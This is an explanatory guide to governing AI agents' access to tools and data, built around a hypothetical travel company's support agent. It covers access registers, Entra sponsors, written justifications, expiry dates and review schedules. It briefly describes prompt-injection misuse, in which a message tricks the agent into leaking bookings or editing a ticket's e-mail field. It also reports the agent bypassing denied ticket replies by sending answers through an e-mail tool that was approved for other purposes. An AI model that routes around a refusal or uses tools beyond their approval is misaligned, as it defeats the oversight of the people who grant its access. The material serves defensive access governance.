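The closest precedent is the inventory of service accounts, which are accounts that programs use to log in. CIS's *5.5*, a safeguard from the Center for Internet Security, requires each entry to have at least a department owner, a review date and a purpose. Those three would help, but they could not show the travel company that the vendor had added an export tool. A fuller record for the customer database might look like this:

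| Field | Entry | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Support agent, which also has the ticket system, e-mail sender and document search | The risk depends on what else the agent can do |
| Server address and operator | The vendor's server address and legal name | A move or a sale becomes noticeable |
| Version | Remote server, no version published; tool definitions saved on 2 March | Later checks need a starting point |
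| Approved tools | `lookup_customer` | Any other tool falls outside the approval |
| Scopes | `customers:read` | The token may permit more than the approved tools do |
| Data reached | Contact details and current bookings | The same scope may later reach more sensitive data |
| Owner | Head of customer support, with a named deputy | Somebody has to justify keeping the grant |
| Purpose | Answering customers' questions about their bookings | Any other use needs its own case |
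| Dependent workflows | Replies to booking tickets; staff can look up bookings on the vendor's website | Whoever blocks the grant can see what will stop |
| Approval date | 2 March | It fixes which state the administrator approved |
| Expiry date | 31 May | The grant ends unless somebody renews it |
| Conditions that void the approval | Any new tool or scope, a new operator, more sensitive data, a new way for the agent to send data out, use by another department, the owner's departure | Staff can recognise a material change without reconstructing the original decision |

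Software can fill in part of this record. Microsoft Entra, a system for managing accounts and permissions, gives agents their own accounts and shows administrators each agent's description, status, responsible people, granted permissions and sign-in logs. People still have to write down the purpose, the dependent workflows and the conditions that void the approval. They also have to check some of the information others give them. For example, Microsoft asks the owner of an internal MCP server to declare its tools, the data it touches, how callers log in and where it runs. Reviewers then connect to the server and compare its tool descriptions with the declaration.

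The version field works well for a package installed on the user's own machine. The NSA advises recording each tool's version, patch history and known security concerns, so that an organisation can quickly find the affected copies when a flaw is disclosed. A `postmark-mcp` user could have checked the version number to see whether they had the release that stole e-mail. The operator of a remote server can change the server's code without publishing a new version number, so its baseline has to include the saved tool definitions and a fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if the text does.

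The record needs to list each scope individually. Entra can give an agent its permissions through a blueprint, a template shared by several agents. Under one setting, the agent inherits every scope the blueprint allows, including any added later. A record that reads "inherits from the support blueprint" would still be accurate after such an addition, but it wouldn't show that the agent's access had grown.

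Void conditions are easier to apply if they name an observable event. Maryland sorts servers into three tiers that determine how they must authenticate. A remote server belongs in the middle tier only if every tool is explicitly read-only. If it adds a tool that isn't read-only, it must be vetted again before anyone uses it. The rules don't count exporting as read-only, so the vendor's `export_customers` would trigger that vetting even though the `customers:read` scope permits the export.

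But Maryland puts servers with confidential data in the top tier from the start, and the rules give no trigger for moving a server out of that tier. The travel company's database could well belong there. The record for the database therefore uses the wording "any new tool", which applies whatever tier the server is in.

### Technical owners and business sponsors

In the travel company's register, the owner is the person who answers for a grant. Microsoft's documentation for Entra uses "owner" for somebody else, which can cause mistakes when a company copies names from one system to the other:

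| | Entra owner | Entra sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person | Developer or IT administrator | Team lead, product manager or other business stakeholder |
| Responsible for | Configuration and credentials | The agent's purpose and whether it still needs its access |
| Required when somebody creates the agent | No | Yes |
| Can disable the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Can re-enable it | Yes | No |

The owner named in the register corresponds to the sponsor in Entra. At the travel company, the head of customer support would be the sponsor and the administrator would be the Entra owner. The administrator can see that the database token works but may not know whether the support team still needs it. The head of customer support does know, but shouldn't have to handle credentials. In Entra, sponsors also request access on the agent's behalf and supply the business justification.

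Microsoft's documentation listed enabling an agent among the sponsor's powers until a correction in September, recorded in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), removed it. A sponsor who suspects a problem can still disable the agent immediately, but only an Entra owner or an administrator can enable it again. Because Entra owners are optional, a company should check that someone who can re-enable a mistakenly disabled agent is available.

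The defaults can undo the separation of roles. If an application creates an agent for a user and nobody names a sponsor, that user becomes the sponsor. According to Simform, a consulting firm, Copilot Studio creates the agent's account as soon as somebody starts building the agent, before any review. A new agent's sponsor is therefore usually the person who built it, who may be a developer who knows little about the business need.

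Entra also accepts groups as sponsors, and every member of the group gets a sponsor's powers. This is convenient in an emergency, but in a group of thirty, each person can easily assume that someone else will do the review. Entra also assigns sponsors to the agent as a whole, but the travel company's agent has four grants that different people might understand best. The register should name one person and a deputy for each grant.

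#### When the sponsor leaves

Microsoft's overview of agent governance says that when a sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra automatically transfers the sponsorship to the sponsor's manager, which is meant to ensure that someone is always accountable. Without such a rule, the travel company's agent could keep running under the name of a former employee who no longer receives its expiry notices.

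Microsoft's pages differ on whether an agent's sponsorship passes to a departing sponsor's manager without a workflow. *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* describes a task that makes the manager a sponsor of each of the agents and removes the departing sponsor. The task requires the manager field in the employee's account to be filled in. In Microsoft's instructions, an administrator chooses this task when setting up a workflow for people who move or leave. But *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* describes sponsorships passing to managers without a workflow or any notification.

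Simform concludes that only a configured workflow protects an organisation. In its example, a finance manager resigns in September, and her manager field has been blank since the department head left in June. To find out what happens in its own systems when a sponsor leaves, an organisation can make a test account the sponsor of a trial agent, run the normal leaver procedure on that account, and then check who the sponsor is.

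Even a transfer that works perfectly passes on only the responsibility for an agent, not an understanding of why it needs its access. Suppose the head of customer support leaves and the operations director inherits the agent. The director never considered whether it needs the customer database, may not know that a narrower scope exists, and has little reason to change a working system. If the director leaves too, responsibility for the grant moves up another level, to somebody who probably knows even less about support tickets. After a few departures, a senior executive could be the recorded sponsor of dozens of agents without having judged whether any of them needs its access.

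A notification helps only a little. The sample message in Microsoft's documentation tells the manager that an employee has moved and that "you have taken over their agent ID sponsorships". It doesn't list the agents or their permissions, or ask for a decision, although an organisation can rewrite the message.

The transfer is still better than an orphaned agent, because the new owner can answer questions and disable the agent in an emergency. The register should list it as temporary custody. The owner field could read "operations director, inherited 4 April, not yet justified", and the grant would end after a fixed period unless the director, or a better owner the director finds, makes a fresh case for it. The departing head of customer support can make this much easier by explaining the grant before leaving. A second sponsor also helps, and *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to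 Microsoft's documentation, lists preview policies that can require a minimum number of sponsors and periodic reconfirmation.

An organisation could instead suspend every grant of access as soon as its owner leaves. No grant would then pass to someone who knows little about it, but a resignation in customer support would stop replies to customers, and managers would soon start listing whoever was least likely to leave as the owner.

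### A justification that could prove wrong

In July 2026 guidance on agents' permissions, Microsoft recommends documenting each agent's purpose as "what it is allowed to do and why". For the customer database, a busy administrator might write:

> The support agent needs read access to the customer database so that it can help customers efficiently.

The sentence is true, but a reviewer can't check it against the logs, because it would be true whether the agent made three lookups a month or read the whole database every night. It would even apply to the export tool, since an agent with every customer's details could presumably help customers efficiently.

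A useful justification commits its writer to something that could turn out to be false. For each scope, it should name the task, the use that the writer expects to see, the narrower option and why it won't do, the worst plausible misuse, and the date or event that ends the need. For `customers:read`, the head of customer support might write:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which task needs this scope? | Finding the booking that a customer has asked about in a ticket |
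| What use do we expect? | 200 to 400 lookups per working day, each with a booking reference that appears in an open ticket |
| Which narrower option did we reject? | `bookings:read`, which hides contact details. The agent has to compare the sender's e-mail address with the one on the booking before it reveals anything |
| What is the worst plausible misuse? | A message tricks the agent into looking up other people's bookings and e-mailing the details to a stranger. Somebody who steals the token could read any customer's record |
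| When does the need end? | On 31 May, or when customers can see their bookings on our website, if that happens sooner |

Reviewers can test these answers against logs and later events. If the agent makes only 12 lookups a day, the need is smaller than the owner thought. A lookup whose reference appears in no open ticket suggests that the agent is being used for something else or has been manipulated. If the company stops comparing e-mail addresses, the reason for rejecting `bookings:read` no longer applies.

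The easiest question to skip is whether narrower access would be enough. ASD's ACSC recommends limiting access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes that an agent needs, and Microsoft similarly distinguishes limits on resources, data and operations. The head of customer support can therefore ask whether the agent could manage with access to fewer customers, fields or operations, or for a shorter period. If the vendor offers nothing narrower, that belongs in the record too, because the vendor may offer it by the next review.

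Describing the misuse makes the writer think about the agent's other tools, such as the e-mail sender, and shows which limits matter. A six-character reference of letters and digits has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible values. If the database has 200,000 current bookings and the references are random, about one guess in 11,000 finds a customer. An attacker who made the agent try 1,000 references an hour would find a customer about every 11 hours, and the log would show far more than 400 lookups a day. With `export_customers`, the same attacker might get all 200,000 in one call. These figures are invented, and real references may be easier to guess, but they show how much the approval's safety depended on looking up one customer at a time.

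The expected use has to be something the logs can confirm. Microsoft recommends logging the agent's identity, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the time, any user it acted for, and an identifier that connects the steps of one task. The NSA found that many MCP products keep no logs or only minimal operational data. If the travel company's host doesn't log which ticket a lookup was for, nobody can check the claim about open tickets. The company should then fix the log or choose another claim before it approves the grant.

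Even good logs may not show that an agent needs a tool, because agents may use a tool simply because they have it. Three hundred lookups a day would show that the agent uses the database, but not that every reply needed it. The owner could also record that booking questions make up at least half of all tickets, or that the agent can't answer them from the ticket alone. A reviewer could then check a few tickets.

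Recording the reason for an agent's access doesn't restrict what the agent can do. Microsoft warns against relying on assurances that an agent "will only do X" in place of enforced permissions. If the owner expects the agent to use only `lookup_customer`, the company should record this and block every other tool.

### When justifications become boilerplate

People who have to fill in long forms soon start copying justifications that were approved before and changing only the name of the system. Approvers who see the same text repeatedly stop reading it, so the organisation has more paperwork without making better decisions. This objection deserves to be taken seriously, because there seems to be no published study of whether written justifications reduce how often agents are given access they don't need.

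The best answer is to require less detail for low-risk access. If a grant is read-only and reaches nothing sensitive, its justification can be a single sentence with a checkable claim, recorded alongside the owner and expiry date. For the travel company's document search, that sentence might be "finds company policies for ticket replies, at least 50 searches a week". Write access and access to sensitive data still require the full set of questions. This shortens only one of the travel company's four forms, because the ticket system and the e-mail sender both allow actions and the database contains personal data. A company with many agents that only search public documents would save much more work.

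The person who requests access shouldn't decide which form applies, because they will be tempted to choose the shorter one. In Maryland, the state's security office assigns every server's tier, rather than the agency. If the office can't confirm that a server's tools are read-only, it treats the server as able to write until the agency or vendor proves otherwise.

A shared catalogue also saves teams from describing the same server repeatedly. Microsoft's internal catalogue lists approved servers with their owners, scopes and data boundaries. In Microsoft's example, a customer support team picks one and has a first version running before lunch, without filing a ticket. But the catalogue entry doesn't include the reason a particular agent needs the server, so a team that takes a connector from the catalogue should still record the task, the expected use and the end date itself.

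Copied text is fairly easy to catch if the form asks for specifics. An approver can paste the justification under a different integration and see whether it still makes sense. "Helps customers efficiently" would fit all four of the travel company's grants, but a claim about booking references in open tickets fits only the database. Numbers can also reveal copying. If ten agents with very different jobs all expect 200 to 400 calls a day, most of the owners probably didn't work out their own estimates.

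## Setting expiry dates and review intervals

The travel company's record lists 31 May as the expiry date for the agent's access to the customer database, and the company has to decide what happens that day if nobody acts. Access can end unless somebody renews it, or 31 May can be a review date, with the agent keeping its access unless a reviewer removes it.

Both arrangements give the same result as long as the head of customer support answers the reminder. They differ when the reminder arrives during a holiday or goes to somebody who left in April. If access ends by default, the lookups stop on 31 May, booking tickets pile up, and somebody asks why within hours. If access continues by default, nobody notices, and the next reminder may go to the same unattended mailbox.

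Ending access by default will sometimes cut off an agent that still needs it. That is annoying, but the complaints make the mistake easy to find. Access that continues by mistake can last for years because nobody complains about it. With an end date, the forgotten "pilot" key would have stopped working even though nobody remembered it.

An end date helps only if renewal takes some thought. If the owner can extend a grant by clicking a link in an e-mail, most owners will click it, and access in effect continues by default. Renewal should require a new written justification that answers the original questions.

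### Access packages in Microsoft Entra

Entra can put an end date on an agent's access through an access package, a bundle of permissions that an administrator defines once and agents then hold for a limited time. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* contrasts this with permissions that an administrator grants directly, which persist indefinitely and bypass any approval process. In the instructions from Microsoft, a package works like this:

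1. An administrator chooses what the package contains. It can hold group memberships, permissions to use an application's API, and administrative roles in Entra. The administrator also sets the number of approval stages, up to three, and how long access lasts.
2. The agent's sponsor requests the package, or the agent requests it through software. An administrator can also assign it directly.
3. Once the approvers accept a request, the agent receives access with a start date and an end date.
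4. As the end date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension if the policy permits one.
5. The extension request can start a new round of approval, in which the approvers confirm that the agent should keep its access.
6. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access on the end date.

According to Microsoft, expiry "forces periodic re-justification", but in step 5 an extension can trigger new approval, which means it may not always do so. An administrator who wants new approval for every renewal should check that the policy requires it, preferably by letting a trial agent's access run until it is due to expire.

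Step 2 also needs some care, because an agent that can request its own access could request it again after it lapses. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* advises against letting AI systems give management-level approvals because they cannot take responsibility. By the same reasoning, an agent may file the request, but a person should write the justification.

The warning in step 4 can also fail to arrive. Microsoft describes it only for agent identities that have a sponsor. An agent that uses a service principal, Entra's general type of account for programs, can also hold a package, but its access might lapse without notice. The company should therefore keep its own calendar of end dates.

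When an access package expires, it also ends only the access that it gave. If an administrator has granted the same permission directly, the agent presumably keeps it. Entra doesn't control the token that the travel company's database vendor issues. The company could have its host block the integration on 31 May, or ask whether the vendor can put an end date on the authorization. It shouldn't rely on the token's own lifetime. Many access tokens expire within hours, but the client can often get a new one without anyone's approval.

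Periodic review was less automated than expiry when Microsoft (2026) answered customers' questions in May. Organisations could require sponsors to verify their agents regularly, but staff said they handled this manually for now.

### What existing rules require

Companies often take their review intervals from security standards. Payment businesses follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, now at version 4.0.1. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53, and FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for US government agencies, builds on it. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security.

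| Rule | Review interval | Does it reach agents? |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, user accounts | At least every six months | It addresses people, but could cover an agent that works through an employee's account |
| PCI DSS, application and system accounts | The business sets it in a risk analysis | Plausibly, if the agent has its own account |
| NIST SP 800-53, accounts and privileges | The organisation sets it | Plausibly, since the controls extend to service accounts and to processes that act for users |
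| FedRAMP | The provider now sets it | Plausibly, and its newer rules mention non-user accounts |
| ISO 27001, access rights | Regular intervals | Guides to it mostly discuss staff who join, change roles or leave |

The six-month rule in PCI DSS covers vendors' accounts, and management must acknowledge that the access remains appropriate, according to the text reproduced by myctrl.tools. For application and system accounts, the standard requires periodic access reviews at a frequency the business sets in its own risk analysis, according to Schellman, a firm that assesses companies against such standards. WithPCI, a compliance website, recommends six months for these accounts too, although the standard does not.

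PCI DSS sets a fixed limit on the review interval only for people, although the PCI Security Standards Council says that system accounts pose more inherent risk because they often run with elevated access. A business that takes its risk analysis seriously might therefore review an agent's access more often than its staff's, but a careless business could choose a much longer interval.

WithPCI's *Appendix G* defines system accounts as accounts that perform tasks and that individuals don't typically use. An agent with its own account fits that definition. The travel company's case is less clear, because the administrator logged in to authorize the database connection. If the vendor treats the token as part of the administrator's account, a reviewer would ask whether the administrator's job requires the access and might never consider the agent. PCI DSS applies only where card data is involved,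 and the customer database holds none so far. For businesses that handle card data, the PCI Security Standards Council says using AI does not exempt them from any applicable requirement.

NIST leaves the interval blank for each organisation to fill in. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* reproduces the current text, which has one control for reviewing accounts and another for checking whether privileges are still needed. A further control disables accounts that have expired or have been inactive for a set period. NIST is also preparing versions of its catalogue for single agents and for groups of agents, but in October 2026 NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still described them as future work. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new official name for AI.)

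FedRAMP used to set the review intervals that NIST leaves open. Its earlier baseline for the most sensitive systems required providers to review privileged access monthly, other access every six months, and the need for privileges at least once a year. Older compliance guides, including Microsoft's *Configure identity access controls to meet FedRAMP High Impact level*, still repeat these intervals, but FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* now lists no assigned values for account reviews. Services already certified under the older scheme generally have to adopt the change at their first independent assessment completed after 1 January 2027.

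FedRAMP explains the change in *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), arguing that a minimum requirement effectively becomes a maximum. It says providers told to do something every 30 days aim for that interval, even when their commercial product does it daily. The notice offers no data for this, though it matches how people tend to treat deadlines. FedRAMP's *Identity and Access Management* (2026), part of the newer scheme, sets no number of days and calls for authorization to be "persistently reviewed" for all user and non-user accounts.

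CertBetter's *How to Handle Access Control Under ISO 27001* says the standard requires access reviews at regular intervals, and that the right frequency depends on sensitivity and risk. ISMS.online advises reviewing privileged rights at least once a year or after significant changes. Neither account rules out including agents in these reviews, but a reviewer who works from staff lists will not find them.

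None of these rules gives a fixed interval designed for agents. The most specific advice is in *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, where AWS, Amazon's cloud service, recommends matching the interval to each agent's risk. It lists two common mistakes: reviewing permissions only once a year or after an incident, and giving every agent the same interval. AWS says agents with broad permissions, or with tools that change things, need frequent reviews, but it doesn't specify how many days apart. Between reviews, it recommends checking automated findings weekly and sending an immediate alert whenever somebody changes an agent's permissions. Those alerts cover permissions inside AWS, so they would not reveal a new tool on an outside vendor's server.

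### How long a change waits for a review

If a company reviews an integration every T days, and a material change is equally likely to come on any day between two reviews, the change goes unreviewed for T/2 days on average. The database vendor's export tool arrived on day 47 of a 90-day period, so it would go unreviewed for 43 days.

A review can also miss the change, for instance because the reviewer approves a long list without reading it. Let d be the chance that any one review catches it. On average it takes 1/d reviews to catch the change, just as it takes two tosses of a coin on average to get heads. The change waits T/2 days for the first review and another T days for each further one, so the average wait is

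T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

When d is 1, this is T/2 again. When d is 0.5, it is 1.5T, or three times as long. With quarterly reviews that catch half of what they should, a change would stay in place for 135 days on average.

Multiplying the wait by the number of changes lets us compare schedules. The hypothetical organisation has 40 integrations, each with an invented rate of 0.6 material changes a year, for a total of 24 changes a year. An integration-day of exposure is one day on which one integration runs with a material change that nobody has considered. If an integration has two such changes at once, each counts. The illustrative figures below assume that reviews miss nothing and that a year has 360 days, so a quarter has 90.

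| Schedule | Scheduled reviews a year | Average wait | Integration-days of exposure a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 40 | 180 days | 4,320 |
| Quarterly | 160 | 45 days | 1,080 |
| Monthly | 480 | 15 days | 360 |
| Quarterly, with a daily scan that catches 80% of changes | 160 | 9.4 days | 226 |

Going from quarterly to monthly reviews cuts exposure by two thirds but triples the work. The reduction is smaller if the extra work makes reviewers careless. If monthly reviewers catch only half of the changes, the average wait before a change is caught is 1.5 × 30 = 45 days, the same as with careful quarterly reviews. The organisation would do 320 more reviews a year without reducing its exposure.

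A daily software scan that compares each integration with its approved baseline does better on these numbers. It catches 19.2 of the 24 changes after an average of half a day, for a total of 9.6 integration-days. The other 4.8 changes wait an average of 45 days for the quarterly review, which adds 216 integration-days. This assumes someone deals with each alert on the day it arrives.

Someone also has to check those alerts. If each of the 40 integrations changes six times a year, there are 240 changes, most of them trivial. If the scan catches 80% of them, it produces 192 alerts, of which only about 19 concern material changes. Adding the 160 reviews brings the total to 352 a year, which is still below the 480 monthly reviews. Alerts about trivial changes, such as a corrected spelling mistake, shouldn't take long to check.

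The result depends on how much the scan catches. If it catches a share s of the material changes, the exposure is

24 × [0.5s + 45(1 − s)] = 1,080 − 1,068s

If the scan catches 50% of material changes, the exposure is 546 integration-days, which is worse than with monthly reviews. The scan has to catch about 67% to match them. A scan that reads only tool definitions probably can't do that, because only three of the six yearly changes in the invented example affect the tool. If every kind of change is equally likely to be material, the scan catches only half even when it misses nothing in the tools. A scan that also compares scopes and neighbouring tools, which each change once a year, could catch five sixths, or 83%, so the 80% in the table requires a broad scan that works almost perfectly. That scan would still miss an owner's departure, and it would catch less than 83% if new code were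 placed behind an unchanged definition.

The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of ignored reviews. Suppose owners ignore one review request in five. If access continues by default, an ignored review catches nothing, so d is at most 0.8 and the exposure under quarterly reviews rises from 1,080 to 1,620 integration-days. If access ends by default, the exposure stays at 1,080, because an ignored review ends the grant. But 32 of the 160 reviews would then shut off an integration because nobody answered, including some integrations in daily use.

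### A schedule for the travel company

Counting integration-days treats a day of unnoticed change in the customer database like a day in the document search, although the first could do far more damage. To allow for this, let an integration have m material changes a year, each causing an expected harm h for every day it waits. With n reviews a year, a change waits 180/n days on average. If each review costs k, the yearly cost of reviews and harm together is

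kn + 180mh/n

which is lowest when n = √(180mh/k). The number of reviews should therefore grow with the square root of the harm. An integration whose changes would do nine times as much harm deserves three times as many reviews.

No company knows h in pounds, but an administrator can guess at ratios. Suppose that an unnoticed change in the customer database would do four times as much harm per day as one in the ticket system, and sixteen times as much as one in the document search. If the integrations change equally often and cost the same to review, their intervals should be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Starting from the 90 days that the company has already chosen for the database, this gives:

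| Integration | Reason for its place | Longest time before expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Personal data on every customer, on an outside vendor's server | 90 days |
| E-mail sender | Can send whatever the agent has read to anybody | 90 days |
| Ticket system | Writes replies and notes, but only in tickets that customers have opened | 180 days |
| Document search | Read-only, in-house, company policies only | One year |

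This comes to 11 reviews a year, compared with 16 if the company reviewed everything quarterly. The ticket system's interval is debatable, because AWS's criteria treat its ability to write as a reason for frequent reviews, and a cautious company would give it 90 days as well. The document search can go a whole year between reviews only while it searches nothing but policies. If somebody adds staff records, it should be reviewed as often as the database.

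Each figure is a maximum, but FedRAMP's complaint about minimum bars suggests that owners will treat the maximum as the normal choice. So the form could first ask when the need ends, and then show the limit. A grant for a three-week trial should expire after three weeks, even if its tier allows 90 days.

A daily scan should cover all four integrations, whatever their tier. The company might then learn of `export_customers` within a day rather than on 31 May. The expiry date would still matter for changes the scan can't detect, such as a drop in the number of booking questions.

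### When expiry would stop a working agent

People who run live systems have good reason to dislike expiry dates. Suppose an agent's access to a database expires on Sunday, 31 May 2026, and the head of customer support has missed the reminder. The agent loses access on a day when few people are at work to restore it, just as the summer season begins. After one such weekend, managers will demand end dates ten years away, and access will again continue by default.

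The company can avoid most of this harm by setting expiry for a weekday morning and sending notices 30, 14 and 3 days beforehand to the owner, the deputy and the administrator. The first notice has to go out early enough for the slowest approver to respond. Each notice should list the workflows that will stop, which are already in the register, because "replies to booking tickets will stop on Thursday" gets more attention than "your access package is expiring".

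Staggering expiry dates also helps. An organisation with 40 quarterly grants that all expire together has to do 40 reviews in one week and will be strongly tempted to approve them in bulk. Spread over the quarter, they come to about three a week, and a missed notice stops only one integration. If the travel company gives its e-mail sender a shorter first period, ending on 15 April, the e-mail and database reviews will alternate roughly every six and a half weeks. Since each review has to consider the agent's other tools, somebody will check that risky pair twice as often without doing any extra reviews.

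If a review is late for a good reason, a short extension is better than a rushed approval. The company could allow one extension of up to 14 days for the same tools and scopes, approved by somebody other than the owner. Even if all 40 grants in the larger organisation were extended every time, the interval would grow from 90 to 104 days and the exposure from 1,080 to 1,248 integration-days, or about 16%. A second extension should require the full written case, because otherwise owners could keep extending access indefinitely.

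The company can also make expiry easy to reverse. On the end date, the host suspends the grant but keeps the credential for a few days, so an owner who justifies continued access can get it back within minutes. If nobody does so in that time, the company revokes the credential.

A few agents, such as one that passes urgent alarms to engineers at night, would be more dangerous to stop than to leave running on an outdated approval. NIST's notes on account management, reproduced in the earlier baseline from FedRAMP, make a similar exception for "accounts of last resort", which have no automatic removal date. These agents can keep their access by default, but an unanswered review should go to a named manager, who has a week to decide. None of the travel company's four integrations qualifies. If the database grant lapses, staff can look up bookings on the vendor's website until somebody renews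 the grant.

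## Carrying out a review that can end in removal

At a review, somebody decides whether the agent keeps a grant unchanged, keeps part of it or loses it. The travel company lets the ticket-system grant run for up to 180 days, but it holds the first review after one quarter because nobody knows yet how the agent uses the access. The administrator gathers the evidence, and the head of customer support, who owns the grant, makes the case for keeping it. The operations director decides, because the head of customer support asked for the access.

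The director also needs to know what would happen if the grant were removed. If removal would leave customers without replies and nobody has planned for that, the director will keep the grant regardless of the evidence. The register lists the workflows that depend on the grant, and in this case staff could answer tickets by hand for a while.

### Evidence for the ticket system

On 2 March the company approved four tools in the ticket system and two scopes, `tickets:read` and `tickets:write`. The written justification predicted that the agent would answer 400 to 500 tickets per working day and close most of them. For the twelve weeks to 24 May, the administrator finds this (the figures are invented):

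| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Tools used | `read_ticket` 36,400 calls, `post_reply` 27,900, `add_note` 11,200, `update_ticket` 212 |
| Scopes used | Both, every working day |
| Data touched | Messages in the support queue, although `tickets:read` also covers the complaints queue |
| Denied calls | 17 replies that the ticket system refused because a colleague had already closed the ticket |
| Differences from the baseline | Same tools and definitions; the ticket system now also offers the narrower scopes `replies:write` and `notes:write` |
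| The agent's other tools | The same three integrations, but the database vendor has added an export tool |

The administrator checks what the agent did after the 17 denied calls, even though they look trivial. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. In six cases the agent sent its answer through the e-mail sender, which the company had approved only for confirmations. The customers got correct answers and nobody was harmed, but the owner of the e-mail grant should hear about it.

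### Comparing what the agent may do with what it does

AWS describes how to automate part of this comparison for agents that run in its cloud. CloudTrail logs each agent's activity, and IAM Access Analyzer examines the agent's permissions and reports those it hasn't used. Somebody turns these reports into requests for changes, starting with the most severe. At the periodic review, a person looks at the unused permissions again and considers information the software doesn't have, such as whether upcoming work will need one of them. The reviewer then signs off the result.

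The ticket system runs outside AWS, so the travel company does a small version of this by hand. The administrator lists the scopes on the token, works out which tools each scope allows, and counts the calls to each tool. Of the 39,312 calls that used `tickets:write`, 39,100 were replies and notes, which the narrower scopes also allow. A count by scope alone would give only the total, which would suggest that the agent needs `tickets:write`.

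Unused access is common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis which found that accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. Connecting an agent to a large MCP server can immediately give it access it doesn't use. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official server offered more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files.

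Lack of use is a good reason to remove an agent's access to a tool, because removing access that nobody uses rarely stops any work. The strength of that reason depends on how often the task comes up. If a task arises at random, once a year on average, the chance that a quarter passes without it is exp(−0.25), or 78%, so a quarter without use is almost no evidence about whether the agent still needs the tool. For a task that arises once a month on average, the chance is exp(−3), or 5%, so a quarter without use is strong evidence that the task has ended.

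If an agent needs access only for an annual task with a known date, such as a year-end report, the company can remove the access now and grant it again shortly before the task. Emergency access may go unused for years but has to be ready when something breaks. To keep it, the owner should name the emergency and explain why nobody could grant the access in time.

Heavy use doesn't prove that an agent needs a tool either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also notes that agents often choose a tool with more privileges when one with fewer would do. Kern (2026), in a dissertation on managing access in organisations, notes that access logs may be unavailable or ambiguous, and that the law may restrict their use because they can expose how employees work. An agent's logs may contain customers' messages and the names of staff, so they can raise privacy concerns even though the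 agent itself has no privacy to protect.

### The decision on the ticket system

The agent made its last call to `update_ticket` on 13 March. The head of customer support explains that staff have closed tickets since then because customers had complained that the agent closed them too early.

The tool can also change any field in a ticket, including the customer's e-mail address. If the agent takes the sender's address from that field when it checks who is asking about a booking, a message that tricks it into editing the field could let a stranger pass the check. Nobody had considered the two grants together in March.

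The replies match the forecast, at 465 per working day, so there is no reason to remove the whole grant. The director narrows it and records why:

> 28 May 2026: narrowed. The agent keeps `tickets:read`. `replies:write` and `notes:write` replace `tickets:write`, because staff now close tickets and the agent doesn't need to edit them. The ticket system can't yet limit reading to the support queue, so the next review should ask about this again. If the owner wants the agent to close tickets again, that needs a new case. Access next expires on 24 November 2026.

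The administrator then authorises a new token with the three scopes and blocks `update_ticket` in the host. The agent posts a test reply and a test note. The administrator also tries to close a test ticket with the new token, and the ticket system rejects the request, so the limit doesn't depend on the host. The administrator also has to revoke the old token, because it still carries `tickets:write`.

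### How people review employees' access

The director had good evidence about a single grant, but reviewers in large organisations often face long lists of permissions they don't understand. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about such reviews, who described the number, technical complexity and frequency of the decisions, as well as mistakes and exceptional cases. The researchers then designed a clearer interface and had 340 participants compare it with two commercial products. Their interface made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it improved accuracy in only one and reduced it in another.

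Groll, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling*, developed a way to find bad decisions after a review has ended. They tested it on a review at a large telecommunications provider, which according to Kern involved 71,464 decisions about 10,891 employees. Reviewers kept the access in 93.9% of them and removed it in 1.2%. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, contrast that 1.2% with ten experts' estimate that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. The contrast suggests that the reviewers kept too much access, but the experts were guessing about organisations in general, and nobody established how much of this company's access was excessive.

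The method from Groll and colleagues builds a statistical model of each reviewer from that person's past decisions. The other reviewers' models then vote on each permission that a reviewer kept. In part of the company's data, this flagged 33 decisions, and the company's experts agreed that 30 of them were mistakes. In one case, a system administrator had kept permissions for two employees who had left the company. Their manager, who knew they had left, had marked their other permissions for removal.

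Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the right answers. They gave 102 students a one-page description of an invented marketing department and asked each of them to keep or remove 160 permissions, of which exactly half were excessive. A third of the students saw "keep" already selected for every permission, a third saw "remove", and a third saw no selection. The counts below follow from the averages that the researchers report:

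| Answer already selected | Excessive permissions removed, out of 80 | Needed permissions removed by mistake, out of 80 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 8 | 26 minutes |
| Keep | 59 | 7 | 19 minutes |
| Remove | 64 | 13 | 21 minutes |

Even when no answer was preselected, the students left a quarter of the excessive permissions in place. They had all the information they needed and no colleagues who would be annoyed if they removed access. Real reviewers usually have less information and more reason to avoid complaints.

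### How people approve agents' actions

Research on agents has mostly looked at prompts that ask a person to allow a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command, or because they just want a different plan.

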